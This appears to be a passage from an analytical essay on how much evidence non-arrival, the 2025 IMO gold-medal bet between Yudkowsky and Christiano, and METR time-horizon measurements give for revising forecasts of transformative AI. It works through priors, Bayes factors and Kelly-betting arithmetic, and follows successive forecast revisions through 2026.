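Suppose someone gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Transformative AI has a constant hazard of 20% a year on the fast hypothesis and 2% a year on the slow one, so the average hazard is 11%. The probability of no arrival after 5 years is exp(−0.2 × 5) = 37% on the fast hypothesis and exp(−0.02 × 5) = 90% on the slow one. Non-arrival favours the slow hypothesis by a factor of 0.905/0.368 = 2.5, which raises its weight from 50% to 71%. The average hazard falls to 0.29 × 20% + 0.71 × 2% = 7.2%.

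| Years without arrival | Weight on the slow hypothesis | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11% |
| 5 | 71% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 86% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 97% | 2.5% |

The previous section's comparison between two forecasters also applies to one person who gives some probability to both of their hypotheses. This person's median arrival date is 9 years away at the start. After 5 years without arrival, it is 18 years away, because the fast hypothesis had supplied most of the probability for the near future.

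The falling-hazard forecast in the earlier table applies the same idea to a continuous range of hazards. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes a result from Sozou's work on why people and animals discount delayed rewards as they do. If the chance of losing a reward is constant but unknown, one should average over the possible rates. With a suitable spread of rates, the probability that the reward survives for time t is exactly 1/(1 + kt), where k is the average hazard. The table shows this curve with k at 10% a year.

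Cotra's probability climbs slowly after 2040 for a similar reason. She explained that if the models that made her expect transformative AI fairly soon were mostly wrong, she would fall back on simple priors, and her probability would then climb very slowly towards 75%. The longer transformative AI takes to arrive, the more weight those priors should get. If the hazard under the favoured hypothesis rises over time, as it did under Cotra's, that rise increases the average hazard while the shift in weight reduces it, so the average can rise for years before it falls.

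### Semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson worked out the simple-prior approach in most detail while at Open Philanthropy. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much researchers had put into the field and that AGI had not arrived. He asks what that person should have believed in 2021 about when AGI would arrive. He defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

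The traditional answer comes from Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all one knows is that it has risen every day so far. His rule treats each day as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success, and initially treats every value of that chance as equally likely. Applied to AI, after n years without AGI, the rule gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that it will arrive the next year. With 64 such years by 2020, the chance is 1/66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036.

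Laplace's rule also gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. Nobody starting an ambitious research project should believe that. The result also depends on the length of a trial, and counting in months instead of years raises the figure for the first decade to 99%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, suggest a correction for this dependence on trial length. If something has not happened in T years, the corrected rule gives it a t/(T + t) chance of happening in the next t years. This is the falling-hazard curve again, with a median wait of another T years. Davidson distrusts this sort of reasoning on its own. It would be silly to guess that a month-old building will last only one more month, because we know that most buildings last much longer.

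Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

- The first-trial probability, p, is the chance of success in the first year of trying. It expresses how hard AGI looked before anyone had failed at it.
- The number of virtual successes, v, controls how fast failures lower that chance. The more there are, the more stubborn the forecaster.
- The regime start is the date from which failures count.
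- The trial definition says what counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year.

The chance of success on the next trial, after n failures, is:

v / (v/p + n)

The forecaster updates as if they had already seen v successes in v/p trials before the n failures. Laplace's rule is the case with p = 1/2 and v = 1.

Suppose p is 1/100. With one virtual success, 100 years of failure lower the annual chance to 1/200. The same 100 years lower it to 1/1100 with a tenth of a virtual success, and to only 1/110 with ten. Davidson found the last two updates unreasonable and settled on between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes, mostly using 1.

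He found p much harder to estimate. He looked at technologies that scientific fields had set out to build, how rarely technology has transformed work and society, how many transformative technologies people were trying to build in 2020, and how long famous mathematical conjectures take to resolve. The first seemed the most relevant and the conjectures the least. He considered all the resulting arguments fairly weak, but they led him to a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess.

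If the trials are calendar years starting in 1956, with one virtual success, the number of failures reaches 70 at the end of 2026. The table shows the effect of one more failed year.

| First-trial probability | Annual chance after 70 failures | After 71 failures | Davidson's probability of AGI by 2036, as of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 1/120 (0.833%) | 1/121 (0.826%) | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 (0.588%) | 1/171 (0.585%) | 8.9% |
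| 1/300 | 1/370 (0.270%) | 1/371 (0.270%) | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1070 (0.093%) | 1/1071 (0.093%) | 1.5% |

One more year without AGI hardly changes these forecasters' timelines because they never thought AGI was likely in any single year. On Davidson's best guess, 70 years without AGI have cut the annual chance by less than a fifth, from 1/300 to 1/370. This undermines the common argument that people have been trying and failing for so long that AGI can't be close. Anyone whose probability of AGI by 2036 was well below 5% must have got there mainly from a prior that, when research began, AGI was probably hundreds or thousands of years away.

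The failures do count against people who expected AGI quickly. Davidson gives equal starting weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. By 2020 the weights have shifted to 7%, 36% and 56%, for the same reason the slow hypothesis gained weight in the mixture above.

Trials can also be defined by measures other than calendar years. Davidson tried counting each 1% increase in the total research effort so far as a trial and, separately, each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. His central probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% with calendar years, 8% with research effort and 15% with computation. Under the computation version, one doubling of the largest training run counts as about 70 trials, so a year of fast growth without AGI is much more informative than the table suggests. His overall estimates combine all three versions.

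| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, calendar years | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Regime start | 1956 | 85% on 1956, 15% on 2000 | 20% on 1956, 80% on 2000 |
| Starting weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Starting weight on research effort | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
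| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The later start date, 2000, is roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. Starting later raises the estimate because it excludes most of the failures.

Davidson also calculated how his forecast would change if AGI had not arrived by 2025. His central probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 8.0% to 4.6%. Most of that fall is because five of the sixteen years have passed, and a smaller part is because the failures make AGI look harder.

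Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that the framework's results depend heavily on the first-trial probability, which rests on a subjective choice of historical comparisons. It also calls the assumption of a constant chance of success somewhat dubious. A commenter on the LessWrong copy called the framework useless, arguing that AGI has no clear-cut "first trial" and that there is no sensible probability to give it. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* includes the related complaint that technology improves, so later attempts should be more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

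Davidson partly answers that complaint with a version of the model in which AGI requires several steps in sequence. The annual chance of success then starts very low, rises to a peak and slowly declines. If both models give the same chance of success in the first century, their annual chances are within a factor of two of each other after about 50 years. But they agree only because the model with steps includes no information about how many steps remain, and someone watching AI in 2026 has some, even if people disagree about it.

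Davidson admits that his forecast leaves out evidence about how close AGI is, which may be the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term probabilities too high, because AI was so far from general intelligence. Given the progress since then, it more likely makes them too low.

In a later review of published timelines, Epoch AI listed the results of Davidson's framework as 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100, and asked eight of its staff how much they trusted each model. On average they gave Davidson's a weight of 0.28 and Cotra's 2020 model 0.50, but individual weights for Davidson's ranged from 0.08 to 0.50. Someone who gives Davidson's model a weight near 0.50 should barely change their forecast after another year without AGI, while someone who relies on a fast-rising hazard should treat each such year as much stronger evidence against their forecast.

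## From one result to trust in a forecaster: the Mathematical Olympiad bet

The fact that advanced AI has not yet arrived is weak evidence about whom to trust, so people look for smaller questions that resolve sooner. The best-known case is a bet between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected AI to progress more slowly and smoothly than Yudkowsky. They disagreed about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They staked only their reputations, but both gave probabilities in advance, and Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his mind.

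### The terms

The Olympiad is a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Contestants get six problems, three on each of two days, and have four and a half hours each day. Each problem is worth 7 points. A gold medal usually requires five full solutions, though in some years four are enough.

In an online exchange in November 2021, Yudkowsky saw that forecasters on the website Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of doing this by 2025, and said his own probability was at least 16%. Christiano first thought 2025 was out of reach and said 4%. After going through old problems and medal cutoffs, he found some years easier than he remembered and raised his figure to 8% for a gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025.

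He kept the 4% for a harder feat, solving the single hardest problem at one of those Olympiads. To avoid arguing later about which problem was hardest, he defined it as problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging). In those cases it would be problem 3.

Christiano published the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He invited Yudkowsky to name a probability above 16%, which would give Yudkowsky more credit if there was a gold medal and Christiano more credit if there wasn't. Yudkowsky didn't, so Christiano treated his forecast as exactly 16%. The two had also looked for something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano didn't, but couldn't find a clear disagreement that would resolve in time.

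### The result

The first close call came in July 2024. According to *AI achieves silver medal standard* (2024), two Google DeepMind systems solved problems 1, 2, 4 and 6, which put them near the top of the silver range, but they took up to three days on some problems. Christiano had said in advance that he would draw no conclusions from a silver. Solving problem 6 didn't count as solving the hardest problem, because it was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics.

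Before the 2025 Olympiad, Christiano posted detailed conditions for conceding on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The company building the AI had to finish it before 15 July and run it for no more than four and a half hours on each day's problems. The AI had to solve enough problems completely. The company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best one.

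OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal results within days of the contest. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that each company's language model solved problems 1 to 5 and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the cutoff for gold. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's solutions, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that such scores depend heavily on conditions, such as whether a team picks its best attempt before submitting, and he wouldn't comment on results whose method hadn't been disclosed beforehand. Christiano's conditions had addressed some of the same issues. He confirmed that an AI had won gold, and the market resolved to yes.

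Neither model solved problem 6, so the event Christiano had given 4% didn't happen. He earns no credit against Yudkowsky for this, because Yudkowsky never gave a probability. In 2022, a former medallist had warned that Christiano's two figures were too close together. The medallist argued that a specialised AI might score 35 points on a paper like the one from 2015 without coming close to solving a hard combinatorics problem. In 2025 the AIs did score 35 and fail on a combinatorics problem, though they were general-purpose language models.

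### One bit or an eighth of a bit

The gold medal favours Yudkowsky over Christiano by a factor of 0.16/0.08 = 2, or one bit. If no AI had won gold, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by a factor of 0.92/0.84 = 1.095, or 0.13 bits, which he rounded to an eighth of a bit.

A bolder forecast would have increased both the possible gain and the possible loss. If Yudkowsky had said 30%, he would have gained 1.9 bits from the gold medal. Without a gold medal, he would have lost 0.39 bits, three times as much as before.

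A commenter on Christiano's post gave 30%. When asked why the figure was so high, the commenter cited only an intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought. The 30% forecast beats Yudkowsky's by 0.9 bits. The new Manifold market was at 40% or higher at about the same time, which beats his by 1.3 bits. If this result is evidence that Yudkowsky is good at predicting AI, it is stronger evidence that the commenter is.

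### Credit as money

Christiano justified his scoring partly by comparing credit to money. Bits measure how the ratio between two people's bankrolls changes if both bet by the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets to maximize long-run growth.

Suppose a contract costs p and pays 1 if an AI wins gold. Someone who thinks the probability is q, and that q is higher than p, should spend this share of their bankroll on it:

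(q − p) / (1 − p)

Their bankroll then grows to q/p times its size if an AI wins gold, and shrinks to (1 − q)/(1 − p) times its size if none does. Someone whose q is below the price should buy the opposite contract, and their bankroll is multiplied by the same two factors. Dividing Yudkowsky's factor by Christiano's cancels the price and leaves the Bayes factor.

A commenter checked this by giving each man 1,000 units of Manifold's play money. For Yudkowsky to end up with twice as much as Christiano after a gold, Christiano had to stake 333. The commenter chose odds of 9:1, so Yudkowsky put up 37. The result for "no gold" came out slightly low because those odds imply a 10% chance of gold, whereas with equal bankrolls the two men's Kelly stakes match at 12%, the average of their forecasts.

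| | Yudkowsky stakes | Christiano stakes | Bankrolls after gold (Yudkowsky : Christiano) | Bankrolls after no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of 9:1 | 37 | 333 | 1,333 : 667, a factor of 2 | 963 : 1,037, a factor of 1.08 |
| Price of 12% | 45.5 | 333 | 1,333 : 667, a factor of 2 | 954.5 : 1,045.5, a factor of 1.095 |

The bet came up again in February 2025, in the argument about "Bayes points" in the comments on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*. One commenter calculated that buying at 12% and selling at 84%, presumably the market price by then, earns 2.8 bits. Money invested at 12% grows sevenfold when the price reaches 84%, and the base-2 logarithm of 7 is 2.8. But the commenter soon withdrew the figure because it assumes Yudkowsky staked everything he had. Someone who believes 16% and can buy at 12% should stake only 4.5% of their bankroll. The commenter's new estimate was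 about one bit.

The exact figure is a little lower. Yudkowsky's 45.5 units would have grown to 318, giving him 1,273 in total and leaving Christiano with 727. That is a ratio of 1.75, or 0.81 bits. The same calculation works for other prices that commenters and the market page recorded.

| Date | Market price of gold | Ratio of bankrolls | Bits to Yudkowsky so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024, after the silver | 69% | 1.55 | 0.63 |
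| February 2025 | 84% | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| Shortly before the July 2025 Olympiad | 45% | 1.29 | 0.36 |
| After OpenAI's announcement | 93% | 1.89 | 0.91 |
| Resolution | 100% | 2 | 1 |

The bet provided one bit of evidence in total, so an onlooker who moved 0.63 bits towards Yudkowsky after the silver medal, and stayed there, should have moved only another 0.37 bits after the gold.

### What the medal did to Christiano's own forecast

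Christiano also said that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He said it would raise his probability of a hard takeoff, in which AI goes very quickly from modest abilities to vastly superhuman ones, from 30% to perhaps 50%.

Going from 25% to 40% changes the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, so the implied Bayes factor is 2. Combined with his 8%, this means he thought an AI gold medal had a 12.8% chance if transformative AI was coming by 2040 and a 6.4% chance if it wasn't.

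He didn't say what he would conclude if no AI won gold, but his other numbers determine it. His forecast of 25% has to equal the average of his two possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely he thought each was:

0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × x = 25%

This gives x = 23.7%.

| Christiano's belief | Before | After gold | Implied Bayes factor | After no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 2 | 23.7% |
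| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | 2.3 | 28.3% |

The factor for transformative AI equals the factor of 2 between the two forecasters only by coincidence, because this calculation doesn't use Yudkowsky's 16%.

### Why an onlooker should move less

In the original version of his post, Christiano also wrote that if he and Yudkowsky had carried equal weight before the result, Yudkowsky should get twice Christiano's weight after a gold medal, and Christiano should get 1.1 times Yudkowsky's without one.

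A commenter replied that this didn't follow and suggested factors more like 1.05 and 1.005 for an onlooker, mainly because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. Starting from even odds, a factor of 2 moves an onlooker to 67% for Yudkowsky, while a factor of 1.05 moves them to 51.2%.

Christiano answered that his numbers were right for a mixture of experts, an algorithm that weights each forecaster by the probability they gave to what happened. But he agreed that there were good reasons to move less. People want to know whose model of AI is better, and the bet only compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's. People also have other evidence about both men, which overlaps with the evidence from the bet. Christiano moved the claim about weights to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way. He still endorsed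 the algorithm in general.

### Two ways to apply a discount

Tempering means raising the Bayes factor to a power between 0 and 1. An exponent of 1 leaves the factor unchanged, and an exponent of 0 makes it 1, which means no evidence. The commenter's 1.05 corresponds to an exponent of 0.07, because 2^0.07 = 1.05. The 1.005 for no gold corresponds to 0.055, so the two guesses are roughly consistent.

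The other way is to suppose that each man's stated number expresses his worldview only with some probability, λ. Otherwise the number is noise, and the onlooker should give gold the same chance on both worldviews, say 12%. The discounted factor is then:

(0.16λ + 0.12(1 − λ)) / (0.08λ + 0.12(1 − λ))

A factor of 1.05 requires λ to be about 0.07, the same as the exponent. The two methods give similar results for any discount on this bet.

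| Exponent or λ | Factor after gold, tempering | Factor after gold, mixture | Even odds become (mixture) | Factor for Christiano after no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 67% | 1.095 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 58% | 1.05 |
| 0.25 | 1.19 | 1.18 | 54% | 1.02 |
| 0.07 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 51% | 1.006 |

Gamblers discount their own beliefs in much the same way. Under the Kelly rule, someone who can bet at even odds on an event they think is 60% likely should stake 20% of everything they own. *Never Go Full Kelly* points out that many people find this far too much, so they stake a fixed fraction of it instead. *Kelly Bet or Update* justifies the smaller stake on the grounds that it amounts to averaging one's own belief with the market's.

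At a market price of 12%, the numerator and denominator of the mixture formula equal those averages. If Yudkowsky and Christiano had each staked 7.3% of their Kelly amounts, Yudkowsky would have put up 3.3 units and Christiano 24.4. After the gold medal, Yudkowsky would have had 1,024.4 units and Christiano 975.6, a ratio of 1.05.

The two methods differ much more when somebody makes an extreme forecast. Suppose Christiano had stuck with his first reaction and put the chance of gold at 0.1%. The raw factor against him would have been 160. Tempering with an exponent of 0.07 reduces it to 1.43, and the mixture reduces it to about 1.1. If he had said 0%, the raw and tempered factors would both have been infinite, but the mixture would still have given about 1.1. The mixture therefore seems better for offhand forecasts, since people who say something is impossible within five years usually don't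 mean they would bet their life savings on it.

### How large the discount should be

The amount of work behind each forecast matters most here. Christiano doubled his forecast from 4% to 8% within a week because he looked at old Olympiad papers, not because of any news about AI. If he had stayed at 4%, he would have lost by two bits instead of one. A few hours of work moved his forecast by as much as the margin he lost by, and a few more hours might have moved it again. Yudkowsky got his 16% by doubling Metaculus's forecast, and he said at the time that he would have to think more before he could say how much higher to go.

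Christiano pointed out on the market page that Yudkowsky had also picked the question because it was where he most disagreed with Christiano. Anyone who makes enough quick forecasts will get some of them badly wrong. A critic who picks out the worst-looking one will learn more about that forecast than about the person's general judgement.

The question was also only loosely related to the two men's main disagreement. Christiano called it mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Both men were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Christiano expects smooth progress in areas where many people compete, but few had invested in theorem proving, so a sudden jump there wouldn't contradict his view much.

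All of this supports a heavy discount, but a λ of 0.07 looks too low. In the mixture, it means a 93% chance that the two forecasts had nothing to do with the two worldviews. Christiano's account makes that hard to believe. He admitted that he had probably overestimated the difficulty of a contest he knew well, and that wanting to be consistent had kept his forecast low. But he also wrote that public progress in mathematical AI had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected since 2021, and that this mattered more than his biases. If so, his 8% reflected a real expectation that AI would progress more slowly than it did. A λ of around a quarter seems easier to defend, and it would move an onlooker from even odds to 54%.

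How the gold was won could justify a larger or smaller shift. Christiano had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover might solve the more mechanical problems in a year when 28 points were enough for gold. That fits the 2024 silver well, but in 2025 general-purpose language models wrote their proofs in ordinary language and scored 35. This seems worse for his view than a gold medal alone. However, Yudkowsky hadn't given a probability for that route either, so we can't calculate a Bayes factor.

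On the other side, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the 2025 exam was a poor test. Five of its problems were easy to medium, of a kind AI could already solve, and the sixth was "brutal". Both models scored exactly at the gold cutoff, so they might well have missed gold if the exam had included one more hard problem. The commenter who proposed 1.05 had also said that a gold in 2022 should count for more than one in 2025, but the bet treated all four years alike.

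One result can't determine λ. With dozens of forecasts from the same two people, an onlooker could check which discount would have predicted best, but Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to settle on even one question. Until there are more forecasts, the choice between 0.07 and 0.5 is a matter of judgement, and it affects the answer more than anything else in the calculation.

An onlooker can give Yudkowsky little credit for his forecast and still learn a lot about AI from the medal. Someone who shares Christiano's view of what the Olympiad result implies about takeoff should multiply their odds of a hard takeoff by 2.3. That would bring them much closer to Yudkowsky's opinion, even if they trusted his judgement hardly any more than before.

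## Evidence from milestones short of transformative AI

The Olympiad bet took three and a half years to produce one bit of evidence. Measurements of how quickly AI is improving can produce more than that in a single year, because two people who agree that transformative AI almost certainly won't arrive this year may still disagree about how much AI will improve during it.

The best-known measurement of this kind is the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR records how long people need for a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR first estimated that this length doubled every 7 months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. For more recent models, it doubled about every 3.5 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year.

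Suppose A expects the 3.5-month doublings to continue and B expects a return to 7 months. Over the next year A predicts 3.43 doublings and B predicts 1.71. The error bars on time horizons have historically been about a factor of 2 in each direction, as METR (2026) explained in a note on the method's limits. If the errors at the start and end of the year are independent and follow a bell curve, the standard error of the measured growth is about 0.72 doublings. A result that lands exactly on A's prediction then favours A by a factor of:

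exp((3.43 − 1.71)² / (2 × 0.72²)) ≈ 17

That is about 4 bits of evidence. A year without transformative AI provides only 0.07 bits for distinguishing between two forecasters who each assume a constant hazard rate and whose medians are 10 and 30 years away.

Real measurements are often less precise than this. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With that much error in the second measurement, the factor of 17 falls to about 4. A result halfway between the two predictions, roughly sixfold growth, favours neither forecaster however small the measurement errors are.

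### From an indicator to an arrival date

A and B disagreed about the indicator itself, but people with different timelines may not. Someone can expect transformative AI to come late and still expect time horizons to grow quickly, because they think AI will do well on tests and badly in most real jobs. To find what the indicator implies about arrival dates, one first lists the paths that AI progress could take under each hypothesis. One then asks how likely the observed result is on each path and takes the average:

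P(E given H) = sum over paths of P(path given H) × P(E given path)

The Bayes factor is the ratio of these averages for the two hypotheses.

Here "early" means transformative AI arrives by 2035, and "late" means it arrives after that. Suppose time horizons grow fast on 80% of early paths and 30% of late ones. Suppose also that we would measure roughly tenfold growth with a 50% chance if growth is actually fast and a 3% chance if it is slow, which keeps the ratio between the two chances at about 17.

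- Early: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 3% = 40.6%
- Late: 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 3% = 17.1%

The Bayes factor is now only 2.4. A perfect measurement would raise it only to 0.8/0.3 = 2.7, because so many of the late paths also have fast growth. The weights on the paths therefore matter more than the precision of the benchmark. A forecaster should write down the weights before seeing the result, because afterwards it is easy to decide that one's view had allowed for it all along.

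### Fast progress that lengthened a timeline

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, moved his AGI timeline later even though AI had improved faster than its historical average that year. The update seems backwards unless one considers the possible paths to AGI. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives his reasoning.

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought very fast progress was quite plausible because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Time horizons might have reached 8 hours by the time OpenAI released GPT-5 that summer, but they didn't. They doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer run. This was about 50% faster than the long-run rate, but even that speedup could have been a one-time jump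 from a single model, OpenAI's o3.

His milestone was AI that could fully automate AI research and development. He gave probabilities for the start of 2029 and the start of 2033, which divide the future into three periods.

| Full automation of AI research | Start of 2025 | After GPT-5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% | × 0.6 |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% | × 1.2 |
| 2033 or later | 50% | 55% | × 1.1 |

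The last column compares how likely the year's events were, depending on when automation arrives. Greenblatt in effect judged those events twice as likely if automation arrives between 2029 and 2032 as if it arrives before 2029. His odds on automation before 2029 fell by a factor of 1.9, but his odds on automation before 2033 fell by a factor of only 1.2.

The earliest dates became less likely because many of the paths to them required very fast progress in 2025. Suppose 60% of the paths did, while the other 40% had ordinary progress that year followed by a breakthrough. If what happened in 2025 had a 10% chance on the first kind of path and an 80% chance on the second, its average chance across the early dates was 38%. If its chance was about 80% for later dates, the early dates lose roughly half their weight relative to the later ones. Greenblatt concluded that most futures with full automation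 before 2028 now required a breakthrough that broke the trend.

Greenblatt also doubted that steady progress would be fast enough. For AI to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, time horizons would have to double every 96 days, and he put the chance of that at about 25%. Even if that happened, he expected well over a year to pass before AI could fully automate research engineering. Kokotajlo expected a shorter gap. He also put the chance of a strong acceleration in time horizons before AI reached month-long tasks at about 35%, compared with Greenblatt's 10% or 15%.

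How far someone should move on this evidence, and in which direction, depends on where they started. Under Greenblatt's multipliers, a person who had put 50% on automation before 2029, 25% on 2029 to 2032 and 25% on later dates should lower that 50% to 34%. A person who had put nothing on the years before 2029, 20% on 2029 to 2032 and 80% on later dates should raise their probability of automation by 2033 slightly, from 20% to 21%.

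One reader objected that GPT-5 might be a poor guide because OpenAI may have built it to be cheap rather than impressive. Greenblatt replied in the comments on Redwood Research's post that the release had only prompted the write-up and that most of the update came from the rest of the year.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project also lengthened its forecasts in 2025, by more than Greenblatt did, and then shortened them three times in 2026.

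| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | – | – |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New model, with less speed-up from partial automation |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods that use coding speed and revenue |
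| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic |

The milestones differ, so one can't simply read down the columns. The first row comes from the launch of *AI 2027*.

The December 2025 forecast put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the change to lower expectations of how far AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding. The technology journalist 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the new model's central dates as May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, and attributes the delay to limits on electricity, data centres and chips. On either account, the forecasters had mostly changed their minds about how to model AI progress. Such a change can be sensible,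 but it does not rest on an event whose probability could be compared between two forecasts.

The April 2026 revision owed more to events. AI Futures Project added newly tested models, whose time horizons had kept growing at the fast rate seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he reduced the length of the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to do with 80% reliability, from tasks that take people three years to tasks that take one. That change alone shortens his forecast by log2(3) = 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. It rests on his impression of one model, so someone less impressed would have updated less on the same data.

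The authors also judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. A writer at Second Thoughts objected that this figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, and that AI's actual uplift, the amount by which it speeds up work, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then. One of the scenario's authors replied that the leading AI companies' revenue had been at 80% of the prediction but had since exceeded it. The objection is a good one under the formula above, because many people with long timelines also expect high benchmark scores. Uplift would probably separate the hypotheses better if somebody could measure it well.

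In August the group tried to use it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assumed that the speed-up AI gives to programmers, minus 1, grows exponentially. The waiting time is then:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log2((uplift required − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. These give a wait of 5 × log2(19) = 21 months, until May 2028. His overall median was six months earlier because he combined several methods in a fuller model.

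The weakest input is the present uplift, since estimates of it range from almost nothing to a factor of 4. The table varies only that input.

| Present uplift | Where the figure comes from | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's survey of its staff, April 2026 | September 2027 |

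METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff probably gave figures that were too high. So forecasters who agreed about the trend could still make forecasts more than two years apart because they disagreed about the present.

By August the authors thought events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Their timelines shortened only slightly. They were somewhat reassured that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, but this reassurance lasted less than three months.

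### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

People outside the AI companies spent much of 2026 arguing over whether progress had sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. That spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell.

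Much depended on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April and which scored far above the company's earlier trend. Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.9 times if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, but 4.3 times if it began with Opus 4.6. Mythos could have been a single jump or the start of a lasting change, and the data available at that point fitted both explanations about equally well. Only results from later models could distinguish between them, and Anthropic had not released its best models.

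METR saw those models' scores. Its researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and published their conclusions on 5 November. Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues then made a new forecast in the following steps.

They started from METR's estimate of the pace. Anthropic combines its benchmark scores into one index, and since October 2025 that index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's overall judgement that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

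The next step was to estimate how much of this acceleration was due to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused it, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. If the causes multiply, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8 = 1.74. Lifland and colleagues used 1.7. The same calculation with METR's low and high figures of 1.3 and 3 gives 1.2 and 2.4.

A 1.7-fold speed-up of overall progress requires much more than employees each working 1.7 times as fast, because research also depends on experiments, and faster work doesn't supply the computation they need. The authors calculated that this speed-up put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, whereas in August events had been behind it.

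They then checked their August forecasts. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had implied less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026.

### Filtering simulated futures

The AI Futures Project's model draws values for its uncertain inputs at random, simulates the AI progress that follows, and repeats this many times, so it produces a range of dates rather than a single one. To update on METR's estimate, the project kept only the simulated trajectories that matched it and looked at when those reached a Superhuman AI Researcher. This is a crude form of Bayes' rule in which each trajectory either keeps its full weight or drops to zero.

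Among the trajectories with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, the median arrival date was February 2027, only three months later.

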